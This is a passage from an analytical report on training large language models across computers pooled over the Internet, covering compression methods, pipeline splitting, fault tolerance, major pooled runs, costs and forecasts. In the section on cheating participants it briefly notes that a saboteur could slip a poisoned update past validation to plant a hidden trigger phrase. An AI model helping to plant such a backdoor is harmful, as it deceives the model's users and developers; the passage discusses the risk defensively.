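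Another method, Streaming DiLoCo, sends one part of the model at a time while training continues. This spreads out the traffic and avoids much of the waiting, though the total amount of data stays the same. Sarfi and colleagues combined it with SparseLoCo on a model with about a billion parameters, split into three parts. The largest single transfer fell by two thirds, and the final error was practically the same.

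### An example with 72 billion parameters

A full update for a model with 72 billion parameters, at 32 bits per number, is 288 GB. Uploading it at 60 megabits per second takes nearly 11 hours.

Lidin and colleagues used SparseLoCo for a model of this size and sent 64 of every 4,096 values. Each value took 2 bits, plus 12 bits to give its position in the block, since $2^{12} = 4{,}096$. That makes

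$$72 \times 10^9 \times \frac{64}{4{,}096} \times 14 \text{ bits} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{10} \text{ bits} \approx 2 \text{ GB}$$

This is 146 times smaller and takes under five minutes to upload. Positions make up six sevenths of the message. In theory about 7.4 bits per position would be enough, but Lidin and colleagues found that getting close to this took too much extra work. Sarfi and colleagues have since described a code that uses 6.6 bits per position when a block sends 128 values, with a negligible effect on running time.

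Each of Lidin and colleagues' groups took 30 local steps per round, so in total it uploaded about 4,400 times less than it would have with a full exchange after every step. The same reduction would cut the 5,000 years in Epoch AI's example to a little over one year.

That leaves out the downloads, which grow with the number of participants because each group needs the updates from all the others. With 20 groups, the downloads come to about 37 GB per round and take 25 minutes at 200 megabits per second. With 1,000 groups, they would come to about 2 terabytes and take nearly 22 hours. A server could add up the updates first and send everyone the total. But different groups choose different values to send, so the total of many small updates has few zeros left and approaches the size of a full update (144 GB at two bytes per number).

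Lidin and colleagues report that communication took only 70 seconds per round, with downloads of at most 500 megabits per second and uploads of at most 110. These figures are inconsistent, because a 2 GB upload alone takes over two minutes at 110 megabits per second. They would be consistent if the limits were in megabytes per second, but then the participants would have had connections of several gigabits per second, far faster than most homes have.

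Their hardware was also far more powerful than a home computer. Each group needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, because in DiLoCo and SparseLoCo every group has to hold the entire model. At two bytes per parameter, 72 billion parameters take up 144 GB, and training requires extra memory on top of that. A good home graphics card has 24 or 32 GB.

### Splitting the model by layers

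To use smaller machines, developers have to divide the model itself. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* describes the main methods, including tensor parallelism, which splits the calculations inside each layer. The machines then have to combine their results after every one or two matrix multiplications. In its example, a model with 120 layers needs 480 such exchanges per batch. A delay of 9 microseconds per exchange adds about 4 milliseconds to each batch, but a delay of 80 milliseconds, which is plausible for the Internet, adds 38 seconds even if the messages are tiny.

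Pipeline parallelism suits slow links better. Each machine holds a few consecutive layers, called a stage, and passes its output to a machine with the next stage. Machines communicate only between stages. According to Long, a single layer of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model takes about 2 GB, so it easily fits on a home graphics card.

In Avraham and colleagues' system, Agora, several machines hold copies of each stage. Separate programs called trainers, which don't need a graphics card, direct the work. A trainer sends a passage of text to a machine with the first stage, forwards the output to a machine with the second, and so on until the last stage calculates the error. The trainer then goes back through the same machines in reverse order so that each can calculate the gradient for its own layers. Each passage occupies only one stage at a time, so many trainers must run at once to keep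 the machines busy.

Each machine has to constantly receive and send the signals between stages, and these signals are large. In Avraham and colleagues' model, each token's signal is a list of 5,120 numbers. At 32 bits per number, the signal for a passage of 4,096 tokens is 671 million bits, which take over three seconds to send at 200 megabits per second.

They therefore designed the model so that its signals can be compressed about a hundredfold without any loss. Each layer of a language model adds its output to the signal from the layer before. If every layer may only add combinations of the same 51 patterns, 51 numbers per token are enough to describe everything the layers have added. In the same way, two numbers are enough to locate a point on a sheet of paper, even though the paper is in a three-dimensional room. The sender calculates $Z$, and the receiver uses it to recover the full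 signal $X$:

$$Z = (X - K)\,U, \qquad X = K + Z\,U^{\top}$$

$X$ has 4,096 rows and 5,120 columns. $K$ is the part of the signal that both machines can each compute from the tokens and their positions. $U$ contains the 51 patterns, which are at right angles to each other and shared by all stages, and $U^{\top}$ is the same table with rows and columns swapped. Only $Z$, with 51 columns, crosses the Internet. In Avraham and colleagues' tests, restricting the layers in this way did not worsen convergence.

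Slow links between stages are less of a problem for larger models. Doubling the length of the signal for each token doubles the data to send, but it quadruples the number of entries in each layer's matrices, and so the amount of calculation. A machine of a given speed then takes four times as long on each passage and needs only half the bandwidth to keep up. Putting more layers in each stage also helps, because it adds calculation without making the signal larger. But home machines don't have the memory for very large stages, so a bigger model needs more of them, and each extra stage adds another trip across the Internet.

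The copies of each stage also have to stay similar. One layer of Avraham and colleagues' model has about 310 million parameters, which take almost a minute to send at 32 bits each over a link of 200 megabits per second. Agora averages only 5% of a stage's parameters every 20 steps, so it covers all of them in 400 steps. The machines continue training during the exchange, so they apply the result as a correction. Suppose a parameter is 0.50 when an exchange begins, and local training moves it to 0.51 before the average of 0.53 arrives. The machine adds the 0.03 difference between the average and the starting value, which gives 0.54 and preserves the local progress.

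*Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) combines the two approaches by applying SparseLoCo separately to each stage of a split model.

Even with all these savings, Avraham and colleagues set a minimum connection speed of 200 megabits per second and a maximum round-trip delay of 80 milliseconds. The minimum speed is over three times the typical home upload speed, so having a suitable graphics card is not enough to take part.

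### Why reinforcement learning is easier to spread out

In reinforcement learning, separate machines can generate attempts at tasks without contacting each other, and their results are small. An attempt of 10,000 tokens takes about 40 kilobytes as text, while the gradient for a model with 32 billion parameters takes 64 gigabytes at two bytes per number.

Generating attempts also takes a larger share of the time than of the operations. A model generates one token at a time and has to read its parameters from memory for each one, so according to Epoch AI, generating attempts takes more chip-hours than calculating the gradient.

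The machines still need the updated model, and downloading 64 GB takes about 43 minutes at 200 megabits per second. Asynchronous reinforcement learning mostly solves this problem by letting machines generate new attempts with a slightly outdated version, often two to five updates old, while the next version downloads. Because the attempts come from an older version, the central machines also have to run the latest model over each one before they calculate the gradient.

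The largest example in Epoch AI's survey is INTELLECT-2, by the company Prime Intellect. Over 800 machines generated attempts at tasks, which were used to train a model with 32 billion parameters. The project discarded every set of attempts with identical scores, so the machines had to generate even more. Generating attempts used four times as much computing as training the model on them.

However, this distributes only part of the training. Every machine that generates attempts has to run the whole model, and someone has to pre-train that model first. INTELLECT-2 started from an existing model, QwQ-32B.

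### The price in quality

Training in separate groups usually produces a slightly worse model than ordinary training with the same amount of computation. Charles and colleagues measured the difference using 30 local steps per round. With eight groups, the error was 3.9% higher for a model with 35 million parameters but 1.1% higher for one with 2.4 billion. For models with 10 billion parameters, two groups did marginally better than ordinary training and four groups did 0.29% worse.

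These percentages look tiny, but reducing a model's error by even 1% takes a lot of computing. From the same data, Epoch AI estimated that going from one group to eight is equivalent to a 1.5-fold cut in training compute, which means losing a third of it. If every eightfold increase in the number of groups has the same effect, the requirement for 10,000 groups is

$$1.5^{\log_8 10{,}000} \approx 1.5^{4.43} \approx 6$$

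times as much computing as ordinary training. To match Grok 4's run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, 10,000 groups would need about 3 × 10<sup>27</sup>.

This is a very long extrapolation. The formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to their results gives a somewhat higher penalty. The error is proportional to $N^{-0.0985} M^{0.0116}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $M$ the number of groups. If training text grows in proportion to the model, offsetting the extra error from using eight groups instead of one takes about 1.6 times as much computing. With 10,000 groups, it takes almost 9 times as much.

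The true penalty could be lower for very large models, since the gap shrank as models grew. But other experiments suggest it could be higher. When Sarfi and colleagues used 50 local steps and went from 8 groups to 32, DiLoCo's error rose by 4.3%, while the formula predicts 1.6%. SparseLoCo did better than DiLoCo, but its best error still rose by 3.6%. Those models had only 512 million parameters, so the increase may be smaller in larger models.

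Douillard and colleagues found the same limit when they gave each group a fixed amount of work, so that more groups meant more computing in total. Going from 8 groups to 64 multiplied the computing by eight but only improved perplexity from 15.02 to 14.96.

Nobody has published a test with close to 10,000 groups, or with a model as large as the leading ones. The careful comparisons, in which only the training method differs, go up to only about 10 billion parameters. Lidin and colleagues' model is much larger, at 72 billion parameters, and scores about as well as some older models trained in data centres. But those models were trained on different text, so their scores give little evidence of how much the slow links reduced performance. Training a matching model in a data centre would have been too expensive.

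Researchers have also not tested most of the savings together at a large scale. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1, a pooled model with 10 billion parameters, could have been eight times larger on the same connections if its computers had sent a quarter of the values and used 4 bits per number. Training a model eight times larger, with the usual amount of text for its size, takes 64 times as much computing. Epoch AI expects that some of the methods will fail, but that enough will work to keep bandwidth from being the main limit any time soon. That seems right for groups with good connections and their own clusters, but it is much less clear for thousands of home computers, where the download problem and the loss of quality both get worse.

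### Machines that fail and participants who cheat

In ordinary training, one missing machine stops all the others, because none can finish a step without its gradient. A data centre can replace the machine, but people on the Internet switch off their computers without warning, so the training method has to keep working when machines drop out.

Agora's trainers give more work to faster machines and skip those that don't respond. If a machine disappears while the others are averaging their parameters, they finish without it. Any machine that fails two of its last three rounds of averaging has to leave, because its parameters may have drifted too far from the rest.

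Machines that join partway through also cause a problem, because the model they download is out of date by the time the download finishes. For its first 400 steps, a new machine only receives averaged parameters. For the next 100, it processes text to prepare its own training settings, but its parameters don't yet count in the average. In tests with about a billion parameters, training worked despite tenfold differences in machine speed. Quality suffered only when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in averaging.

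This resilience depends partly on machines run by Pluralis Research, the company behind Agora. Only these machines calculate the averages, and they also hold the first and last stages of the model.

Dishonest participants are harder to deal with. They might send random numbers to collect a reward, copy another group's update, or try to damage the model. Checking results by giving every piece of work to two computers, as SETI@home did, would double the computation needed for training.

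Lidin and colleagues used a check called Gauntlet. A program called the validator measures the model's error on a small batch of text, applies a participant's update, and measures the error again. A useful update should reduce the error. This takes far less computing than repeating the participant's work, because the validator only has to run the model forwards on a few passages. The validator tests some of the participants each round and keeps a running ranking of them, similar to chess ratings.

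Gauntlet assigns each participant particular text to train on so that it can detect copying. If a participant has trained on the assigned text, their update should improve the model more on that text than on other text. If the update helps more on randomly chosen text, the participant gets a negative score. The system also scales each update relative to the median size, so that nobody can gain outsized influence over the model by sending enormous numbers. It then combines only the best-scoring updates, and uses a blockchain, a shared public ledger, to coordinate and reward participants.

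Agora relies more on checking machines before they join. Anyone can apply, but a central service first confirms that the new machine is fast enough, that others can reach it and that it runs unmodified software. The service then issues a signed credential, which the other machines can verify themselves. Credentials expire quickly, so the operator can exclude a participant by not renewing theirs. The software check is probably the weakest part, since participants have full control of their own computers and a skilled attacker might be able to fake the result.

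Epoch AI doesn't expect problems of trust and coordination to prevent large pooled runs. That is plausible for lazy or greedy participants, because checks like Gauntlet's make cheating less profitable. A patient saboteur is a bigger worry, because Gauntlet measures the average error on ordinary text. It could easily miss an update that improves the model in general but also trains it to misbehave when a rare phrase appears in its input.

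## Could computers pooled over the public Internet train a leading system?

So far, pooled training has produced capable models, but none close to the leading ones. The largest of the main runs, Covenant-72B, used about a thousandth of the computing that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. But these runs have grown very quickly from almost nothing around 2020, and some of the people behind them expect to overtake the data centres.

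Volunteers organised some of the early runs. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes one from 2021, in which a community with consumer hardware took 22 days to finish training that would have taken a server with eight Nvidia V100 chips more than three months. Companies have organised the main runs since then: Prime Intellect (INTELLECT-1 and INTELLECT-2), Nous Research (Consilience), Covenant AI and Pluralis Research.

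| Run | Date | Parameters | Training tokens | Training FLOP | Participants | Hardware | Who could join |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | November 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | Up to 14 groups at once | Up to 112 H100s | Approved participants |
| INTELLECT-2 | May 2025 | 32 billion | Reinforcement learning only | – | Over 800 machines | Mixed chips | Anyone with suitable hardware |
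| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion (unfinished) | 2.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> | – | – | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | At least 70 in total, 17 at a time on average | At least eight B200s each | Anyone with suitable hardware |
| Pluralis-8B | May to June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3.1 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 330 machines in total, about 60 at a time, plus the company's own | Mostly consumer graphics cards | Anyone with suitable hardware |

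The FLOP figures for Consilience and Covenant-72B come from the formula $C \approx 6ND$. INTELLECT-2 is hard to compare with the others because it started from a finished model.

Research groups have also done smaller runs. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) describes a 2-billion-parameter model trained over the Internet on 16 Nvidia L40S chips. In *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge*, Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026) joined several universities' clusters, but their largest model had only about a billion parameters. They think the problems of training across institutions are still unsolved at the scale needed.

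### How good are the models?

Lidin and colleagues tested Covenant-72B and several other models with the same software and without worked examples in the prompt. Besides MMLU, their tests included ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage.

| Model | Released | Trained in | FLOP | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
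|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | Pooled machines | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 32.7% | 44.8% | 70.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | Data centre | 8.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 41.7% | 45.1% | 76.2% |
| Consilience 40B | 2025 | Pooled machines | 2.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 24.2% | 31.1% | 63.7% |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | Pooled machines | 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 67.1% | 56.8% | 80.6% |
| K2 65B | 2024 | Data centre | 5.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 65.5% | 53.8% | 82.9% |
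| Llama 2 70B | 2023 | Data centre | 8.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 65.6% | 57.4% | 84.3% |

Covenant-72B performed about as well as K2, an open model from the research group LLM360, and took slightly less computing to train. It also roughly matched Llama 2 70B with little more than half the computing. This is decent evidence that training over slow links need not make a model of this size much worse.

But Llama 2 was over two and a half years old when Covenant-72B came out, and K2 was almost two. DeepMind's Chinchilla, an even older model, is a closer match. It scored 67.5% on MMLU in 2022, after 5.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of training. The chat version of Covenant-72B scored 67.4% with five worked examples in the prompt. So a pooled run in 2026 needed about as much computing to reach that score as a data centre had needed in 2022, even though its developers had better web data.

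Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a similar verdict in *ImportAI 449*. He thinks a model like Covenant-72B would have pleased people in 2023 or 2024 but is a bit old-fashioned now. Covenant-72B's chat version solved 26.3% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, compared with 10.7% for Llama 2 70B's chat version. DeepSeek's R1-Zero had averaged 71% on the harder AIME more than a year earlier.

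Consilience shows that pooling more computing doesn't guarantee a better model. It used nearly five times as much computing as INTELLECT-1 but did worse on all three tests, and its MMLU score matched random guessing among four options. Lidin and colleagues tested a copy saved while training was still under way, so a finished version might have done much better.

To show that Pluralis's system worked, Avraham and colleagues compared Pluralis-8B's training error with that of a reference run in a data centre. The reference run had slightly lower error, but it covered only the first 27,000 of Pluralis-8B's 60,000 steps. It also used the same compressed design, so the comparison doesn't measure any quality lost to compression.

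### Who supplied the computing?

Anyone could join the Covenant-72B training run without approval, but each participant needed at least eight B200 GPUs, which ruled out home computers. A server with eight of them costs several hundred thousand dollars. Participants exchanged their updates through storage at Cloudflare, a large commercial provider. In practice, the run connected about 20 small clusters of data-centre hardware.

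Its speed was modest. Each participant processed about 11.8 million tokens per round, and a round took about 21 minutes. With 16.9 participants on average, training on 1.09 trillion tokens would take about 80 days, at an average of about 7 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per second. Each B200 therefore did about 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, less than a quarter of its top speed and only slightly more than a well-run H100 achieves. Lidin and colleagues' utilisation figure of 94.5% is the share of time that the chips spent training instead of waiting for the network, not the share of their top speed that they reached.

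The system also left nearly a third of the updates unused. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates each round, but the system used updates from only 16.9 of them. The surplus was partly deliberate, so that somebody could immediately replace a participant who left.

Pluralis-8B comes much closer to the original idea of pooling ordinary people's hardware. Contributors could use only consumer and workstation graphics cards and the L40S. RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 gaming cards made up 55% of the contributors' machines. Over 40 days, participants joined 669 times and left 607 times. When a large group left at once around training step 40,000, the model's error rose, then recovered within a few thousand steps.

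Although its machines were connected by ordinary Internet links, the system processed 4.2 tokens for every 10<sup>12</sup> operations its chips could theoretically perform, 63% of the figure for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a cluster of H100s.

These weren't typical home computers, however. The entry rules required at least 80 gigabytes of main memory, more than most gaming computers have, and the median machine had 504 gigabytes. That much memory is normal in a server, so many contributors were probably using professional or rented machines.

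Pluralis also supplied much of the computing itself. Its machines ran the model's first and last stages, which had 30% of the total rated speed, and it kept four machines in each of the five middle stages. If those machines were about as fast as the contributors', Pluralis provided nearly half of the computing.

All the chips together had a rated speed of about 4 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per second, equal to that of 40 H100s. At the October 2026 rental price, the same amount of training would cost about $59,000 in a well-run data centre, compared with about $900,000 for Covenant-72B and about $950 million for Grok 4.

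### The claim of a 107-billion-parameter model

In a press release that month, another company, 0G Labs (2026), said it had trained a larger model in July 2025, eight months before Covenant-72B. The company said the model had 107 billion parameters and called it the largest decentralised AI model on record.

The research behind the claim is much more limited. In *DiLoCoX*, Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used 160 Nvidia A800 chips in 20 servers. To emulate a slow network, they used software to limit the connections between servers to 1 gigabit per second. This is a reasonable way to test a method, but it leaves out most of what makes training over the Internet difficult, such as long delays, unreliable machines and owners who don't know each other.

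They also trained the model for only 4,000 steps, on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 100 million words. They don't give the total number of tokens, but the system processed 3,728 per second, so even a month of training would have covered fewer than 10 billion. Training on the usual 20 tokens per parameter would have taken 18 years at that speed.

The results look like those of a model near the start of its training. It reached an error of 4.20, while a model with 1.3 billion parameters reached 4.27 with the same method, so 80 times as many parameters made almost no difference. Ordinary training reached 3.90. Qi and colleagues call the degradation negligible, but a gap of 0.30 is large by the standards of language models. (The predicted gap between Gopher and Chinchilla was 0.025.)

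0G Labs also advertises a 357-fold improvement in communication efficiency. The baseline is ordinary training on the same restricted network, which ran at only 10.4 tokens per second, so the figure does not show how the method compares with training in a data centre.

So the experiment is evidence that the software can run a very large model over slow links, but Covenant-72B is still the greater achievement as a trained model. In the same press release, 0G Labs said it had begun retraining its model publicly and would release the result.

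### Could pooled runs catch up?

Epoch AI published the most careful forecast in December 2025. It found that the computing used in the largest pooled runs had increased about 600,000-fold since 2020, or roughly 20-fold a year, while the largest training runs overall grew fivefold a year. It put the gap between them at about 1,000-fold. If both trends continue, pooled runs gain a factor of four each year, so they catch up after

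$$\frac{\ln 1{,}000}{\ln (20/5)} \approx 5 \text{ years}$$

Epoch AI's own estimate is five and a half years, but it doesn't expect this to happen. It thinks pooled training at the scale of the leading systems is probably feasible, but that developers who attempt it are unlikely to gather enough computing power this decade.

There are good reasons to doubt that growth of 20-fold a year can last, because it started from a very low base. The largest pooled runs in the forecast used up to 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, so a 600,000-fold increase implies they started at about 10<sup>18</sup>, which one H100 can do in under an hour. Going from a small experiment to a few dozen machines is much easier than recruiting thousands of new participants for each further step.

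The 2026 runs have so far fallen short of the trend. Growing 20-fold from Consilience's 2.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP would mean a run of about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by the end of the year. Covenant-72B used less than a tenth of that, and Pluralis-8B about a two-hundredth. One year is a short test, though, and a single large run could bring growth back to the trend.

The starting gap may also be larger than Epoch AI estimated. It put the effective speed of Templar, the network that trained Covenant-72B, at 9 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second, about 300 times slower than a leading data centre. At that speed, training Covenant-72B would have taken six days, but it took 80. Unless Templar had many other machines at work, its effective speed was about 13 times lower than Epoch AI's estimate, and the data centre was around 4,000 times faster.

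BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes a more ambitious plan to train a trillion-parameter model on the same part of the blockchain network that hosted Covenant-72B. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a model that uses all of its trillion parameters for every token would need 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which would take 56 years at Covenant-72B's speed. A model that uses only some of its parameters for each token would need far less computation, but the network would still have to grow a great deal.

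### Folding@home and Bitcoin

To judge how far pooled training could grow, Epoch AI looked at two much larger networks.

Folding@home is a volunteer project that simulates how proteins move, mainly to help with drug research. At its peak in 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, it reached 2.43 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second. Over 100 days that comes to

$$2.43 \times 10^{18} \times 100 \times 86{,}400 \approx 2 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

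which is about what GPT-4 needed. This would make it over 40 times larger than Covenant-72B.

But the calculation assumes that the peak lasts for 100 days. Long, the founder of Pluralis, says Folding@home's peak was temporary and its normal capacity much lower, and his figure for March 2020 is only half as high. The pandemic also gave people an unusually strong reason to take part, and it is hard to imagine a similar rush to help train a chatbot.

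The jobs were also independent, as they were in SETI@home. A slow connection or a small memory mattered little, so the total included machines that Agora would reject. Epoch AI's extrapolation suggests that training across 10,000 groups needs six times as much computing for the same quality. If that held here, the 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would be worth about 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup>, roughly what DeepSeek used for V3 in 2024. But graphics cards have improved since 2020, especially at the low-precision arithmetic used in AI, so the same number of volunteers could now contribute much more.

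Bitcoin is a better example of how much computing equipment money can attract. Its "miners" run computers that compete to solve a numerical puzzle, and the winners receive new coins. Epoch AI valued all of this equipment at about $30 billion. The same sum would pay for an AI data centre with a power supply of about a gigawatt, which could train a model with 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, six times as much as was used to train Grok 4.

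Bitcoin chips are no use for training AI, because they can do little except solve the puzzle. But the example shows that an open network can attract $30 billion of investment from strangers. Conditions were favourable, because anyone can check a Bitcoin solution almost instantly and the network pays for it automatically. A training update is much harder to check, and there is no revenue to share until the finished model earns money. Large Bitcoin miners also build warehouses full of specialised machines near cheap electricity. If AI followed the same path, the pooled network would consist largely of data centres.

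Both comparisons suggest that pooled training would reach the limit of the computing power available to it before it caught up with the largest company runs. If it grew 20-fold a year, it would go from Covenant-72B's level to the Folding@home figure in about 15 months and to the Bitcoin figure in less than three years. By then, if the largest company runs grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, they would use about 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, almost 18 times the Bitcoin figure.

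### What could consumer chips supply?

During the most stable period of the Pluralis-8B run, the five middle stages had about 75 machines with a combined rated speed of 2.8 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per second, and they achieved about 20% of it. Each machine therefore averaged about 7.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> useful operations per second, a little under a fifth of the speed of a well-run H100.

To perform 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 8.6 months, the longest sensible training run by Epoch AI's estimates, such a network would need

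$$\frac{5 \times 10^{26}}{7.5 \times 10^{13} \times 2.24 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds}} \approx 300{,}000 \text{ machines}$$

running day and night. With the sixfold loss of quality, it would need 1.8 million. The loss might be smaller in a system like Agora, because thousands of machines could share one copy of a very large model, which leaves fewer copies to drift apart. But then each passage of text would have to cross the Internet hundreds or thousands of times.

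Enough graphics cards probably exist, since a few hundred thousand is a small part of the gaming market. The difficulty is getting their owners to join and stay. SETI@home attracted more than five million people over the years, with about a million at its peak, but it accepted almost any computer and could wait for slow ones.

Contributors' software at 612 Internet addresses made 3.3 million requests to join Pluralis-8B. The system turned away 99.98% of these requests, mostly because all 60 places were taken. If each address had contributed one average machine, their combined rated speed would have matched that of about 200 H100s. A run like Grok 4's would need nearly 500 times as many participants, even before accounting for any loss of quality.

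### The case for pooled hardware

Long set out a serious argument for pooled training in 2024. He thinks the price of training matters less than the size of the largest model a network can train, since users will switch to whichever model is best. In his view, an open network that can gather more computing power than any company will eventually have the best model. He noted that Bitcoin miners used an average of 17 gigawatts in 2022, while the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to have by the end of 2024 would use 0.24 gigawatts.

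Jake Brukhman goes further in *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (Fair Observer, July 2026). He argues that people have already paid for their devices, which need no special cooling and sit where electricity is cheap or surplus. He says that if contributors received a share of a model's earnings, open AI would no longer depend on companies willing to lose money on it. He compares today's data centres to the mainframes that personal computers displaced.

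Brukhman has a financial interest in this outcome because he co-founded CoinFund, an investment firm that has backed both Pluralis and Prime Intellect. (Long thanks him for comments on a draft of the 2024 essay.) That interest doesn't make his arguments wrong, but he does get some facts wrong. He writes that Pluralis trained its model across thousands of chips, whereas Avraham and colleagues count 330 contributor machines, with about 60 taking part at any time.

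His estimate that facilities maintenance and cooling make up around half of a data centre's total cost also looks too high for AI. In the earlier estimate for New Carlisle, running costs were only 16 cents of the $1.11 per chip-hour. The other 95 cents includes the building and its cooling equipment, but chips are the main expense.

The strongest part of the argument for pooling is that idle hardware is cheap to use. If one of the machines in Pluralis's network uses 400 watts and its owner pays 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly the average for American households, its electricity costs about 7 cents an hour. The machine does a little under a fifth of the work of an H100, so an hour of its work would be worth about 51 cents at October's H100 rental price. On these figures, the owner could undercut a data centre and still make a decent profit.

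That profit depends heavily on how much quality the network loses. If the network needs six times as much computing to produce an equally good model, an hour of work is worth only 8.6 cents, which barely covers the electricity. If it needs three times as much, an hour is worth 17 cents. There is also nothing left to pay the people who run and check the network.

Data centres also use electricity more efficiently. An H100 uses 700 watts but does over five times as much useful work as the 400-watt machine, so the 400-watt machine needs about three times as much electricity for the same result. Even if cooling and other overheads added two thirds to the data centre's consumption, the machine would need almost twice as much. Surplus solar or landfill-gas power could offset this, but somebody would have to install computers where that power is available.

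Idle data-centre chips are faster. Epoch AI counted the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s in December 2025, 1% of which would be enough for a training run larger than Grok 4's. But owners can rent out their chips, and the sharp rise in prices during 2026 suggests that few good ones stood idle. A pooled project would have to pay close to the market price, and for similar money it could rent a cluster with fast connections. University chips are cheaper to borrow, but Luo and colleagues describe a mix of old and new models, incompatible software and firewalls that block incoming connections.

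### Who gets paid, and who is in control?

Participants in the Covenant-72B training run earned TAO, the digital currency of the blockchain network Bittensor. These payments attracted enough data-centre chips to complete the run, but Lidin and colleagues had to extend the training schedule because fewer participants than expected took part. According to TAO Daily's *Covenant AI's TGIF Recap*, the price of TAO and the cost of B200 chips left participants little room to improve their performance, which no longer rose as it had in earlier, smaller runs.

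In April 2026, a month after the model's release, Covenant AI left Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling the network while claiming not to, and of cutting off payments to Covenant's projects. Bittensor's token, TAO, fell 15%, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%*. A similar fall during a training run would reduce every participant's pay at once, and those who rent their chips might have to leave.

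Pluralis hopes to solve the payment problem through shared ownership. If anyone can download a finished model, competitors can offer it without paying the people who trained it. Pluralis would give each contributor only one part of the model. A contributor could still try to collect the other parts over time, so *Unextractable Protocol Models* proposes to keep changing the parts in ways that cancel out across the whole model. Parts copied at different times then don't fit together. Users would have to go through the network to run the model, and the network could share their fees among contributors.

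This could give people a lasting reason to contribute, which SETI@home never needed and Covenant AI struggled to provide. But Pluralis-8B doesn't yet demonstrate it. Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever has all the weights, but Pluralis had its own machines in every stage and regularly saved the model to cloud storage, so it could have assembled a full copy. A network that no company controls would also need someone else to decide who may join, what to train on and how to divide the income.

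People who just want a powerful open model may do better with a donated cluster. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) describes a model that the open research project Marin finished pre-training in November 2026. The model has 535 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them for each token. Training it on 18 trillion tokens took about 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B. A foundation set up by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife provided the computing, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026).

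### The companies are growing too

Long's comparison with Bitcoin is much weaker now than it was in 2024. At 700 watts per H100-equivalent, the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would use 14 gigawatts, not far below Bitcoin's 17. OpenAI's computing budget for 2026 alone is larger than Epoch AI's estimate for all of Bitcoin's equipment.

Single clusters are also now much faster than the volunteer networks. In November 2026, Nvidia reported training a model at 1.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per second on 12,288 of its GB300 chips, according to *Nvidia разогнала обучение ИИ-моделей до 13 эксафлопс на 12 288 ускорителях* (2026). This is over five times Folding@home's peak speed and nearly 200 times the training speed of Covenant-72B. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has 550,000 Nvidia chips of this generation and the one before it, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*, whereas training Covenant-72B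 took at most about 160 B200s.

Pooled training could take the lead if the companies' training runs stopped growing, for example because investors lost patience. If the largest company run stayed at about 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, where the fivefold trend puts it in December 2026, and pooled runs grew 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B's level, pooled runs would catch up in about three years. Pooled projects would also need to attract somewhat more money than all of Bitcoin's equipment cost, and more still to make up for the quality lost by training over slow links.

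## What can large technology firms do with their own data centres?

Large technology firms already own most of the chips that a pooled project would have to attract. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the AI computing power that Epoch AI tracks, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter of the world total, equivalent to about 5 million H100 chips, and Meta held about 10%. Epoch AI attributes Google's lead to the TPU, an AI chip that Google designs itself.

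These figures are rough because they compare chips by top speed alone, although memory and software also affect a chip's usefulness, and because they include chips not yet installed. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running if chips take three months to go from sale to service, or about 12 million if they take six.

### How much do AI developers use?

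The biggest owners and the biggest AI developers are only partly the same companies. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud providers. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs each get a share of their parent company's chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing each of the five largest developers used for research, training and serving users in December 2025:

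| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceX (xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

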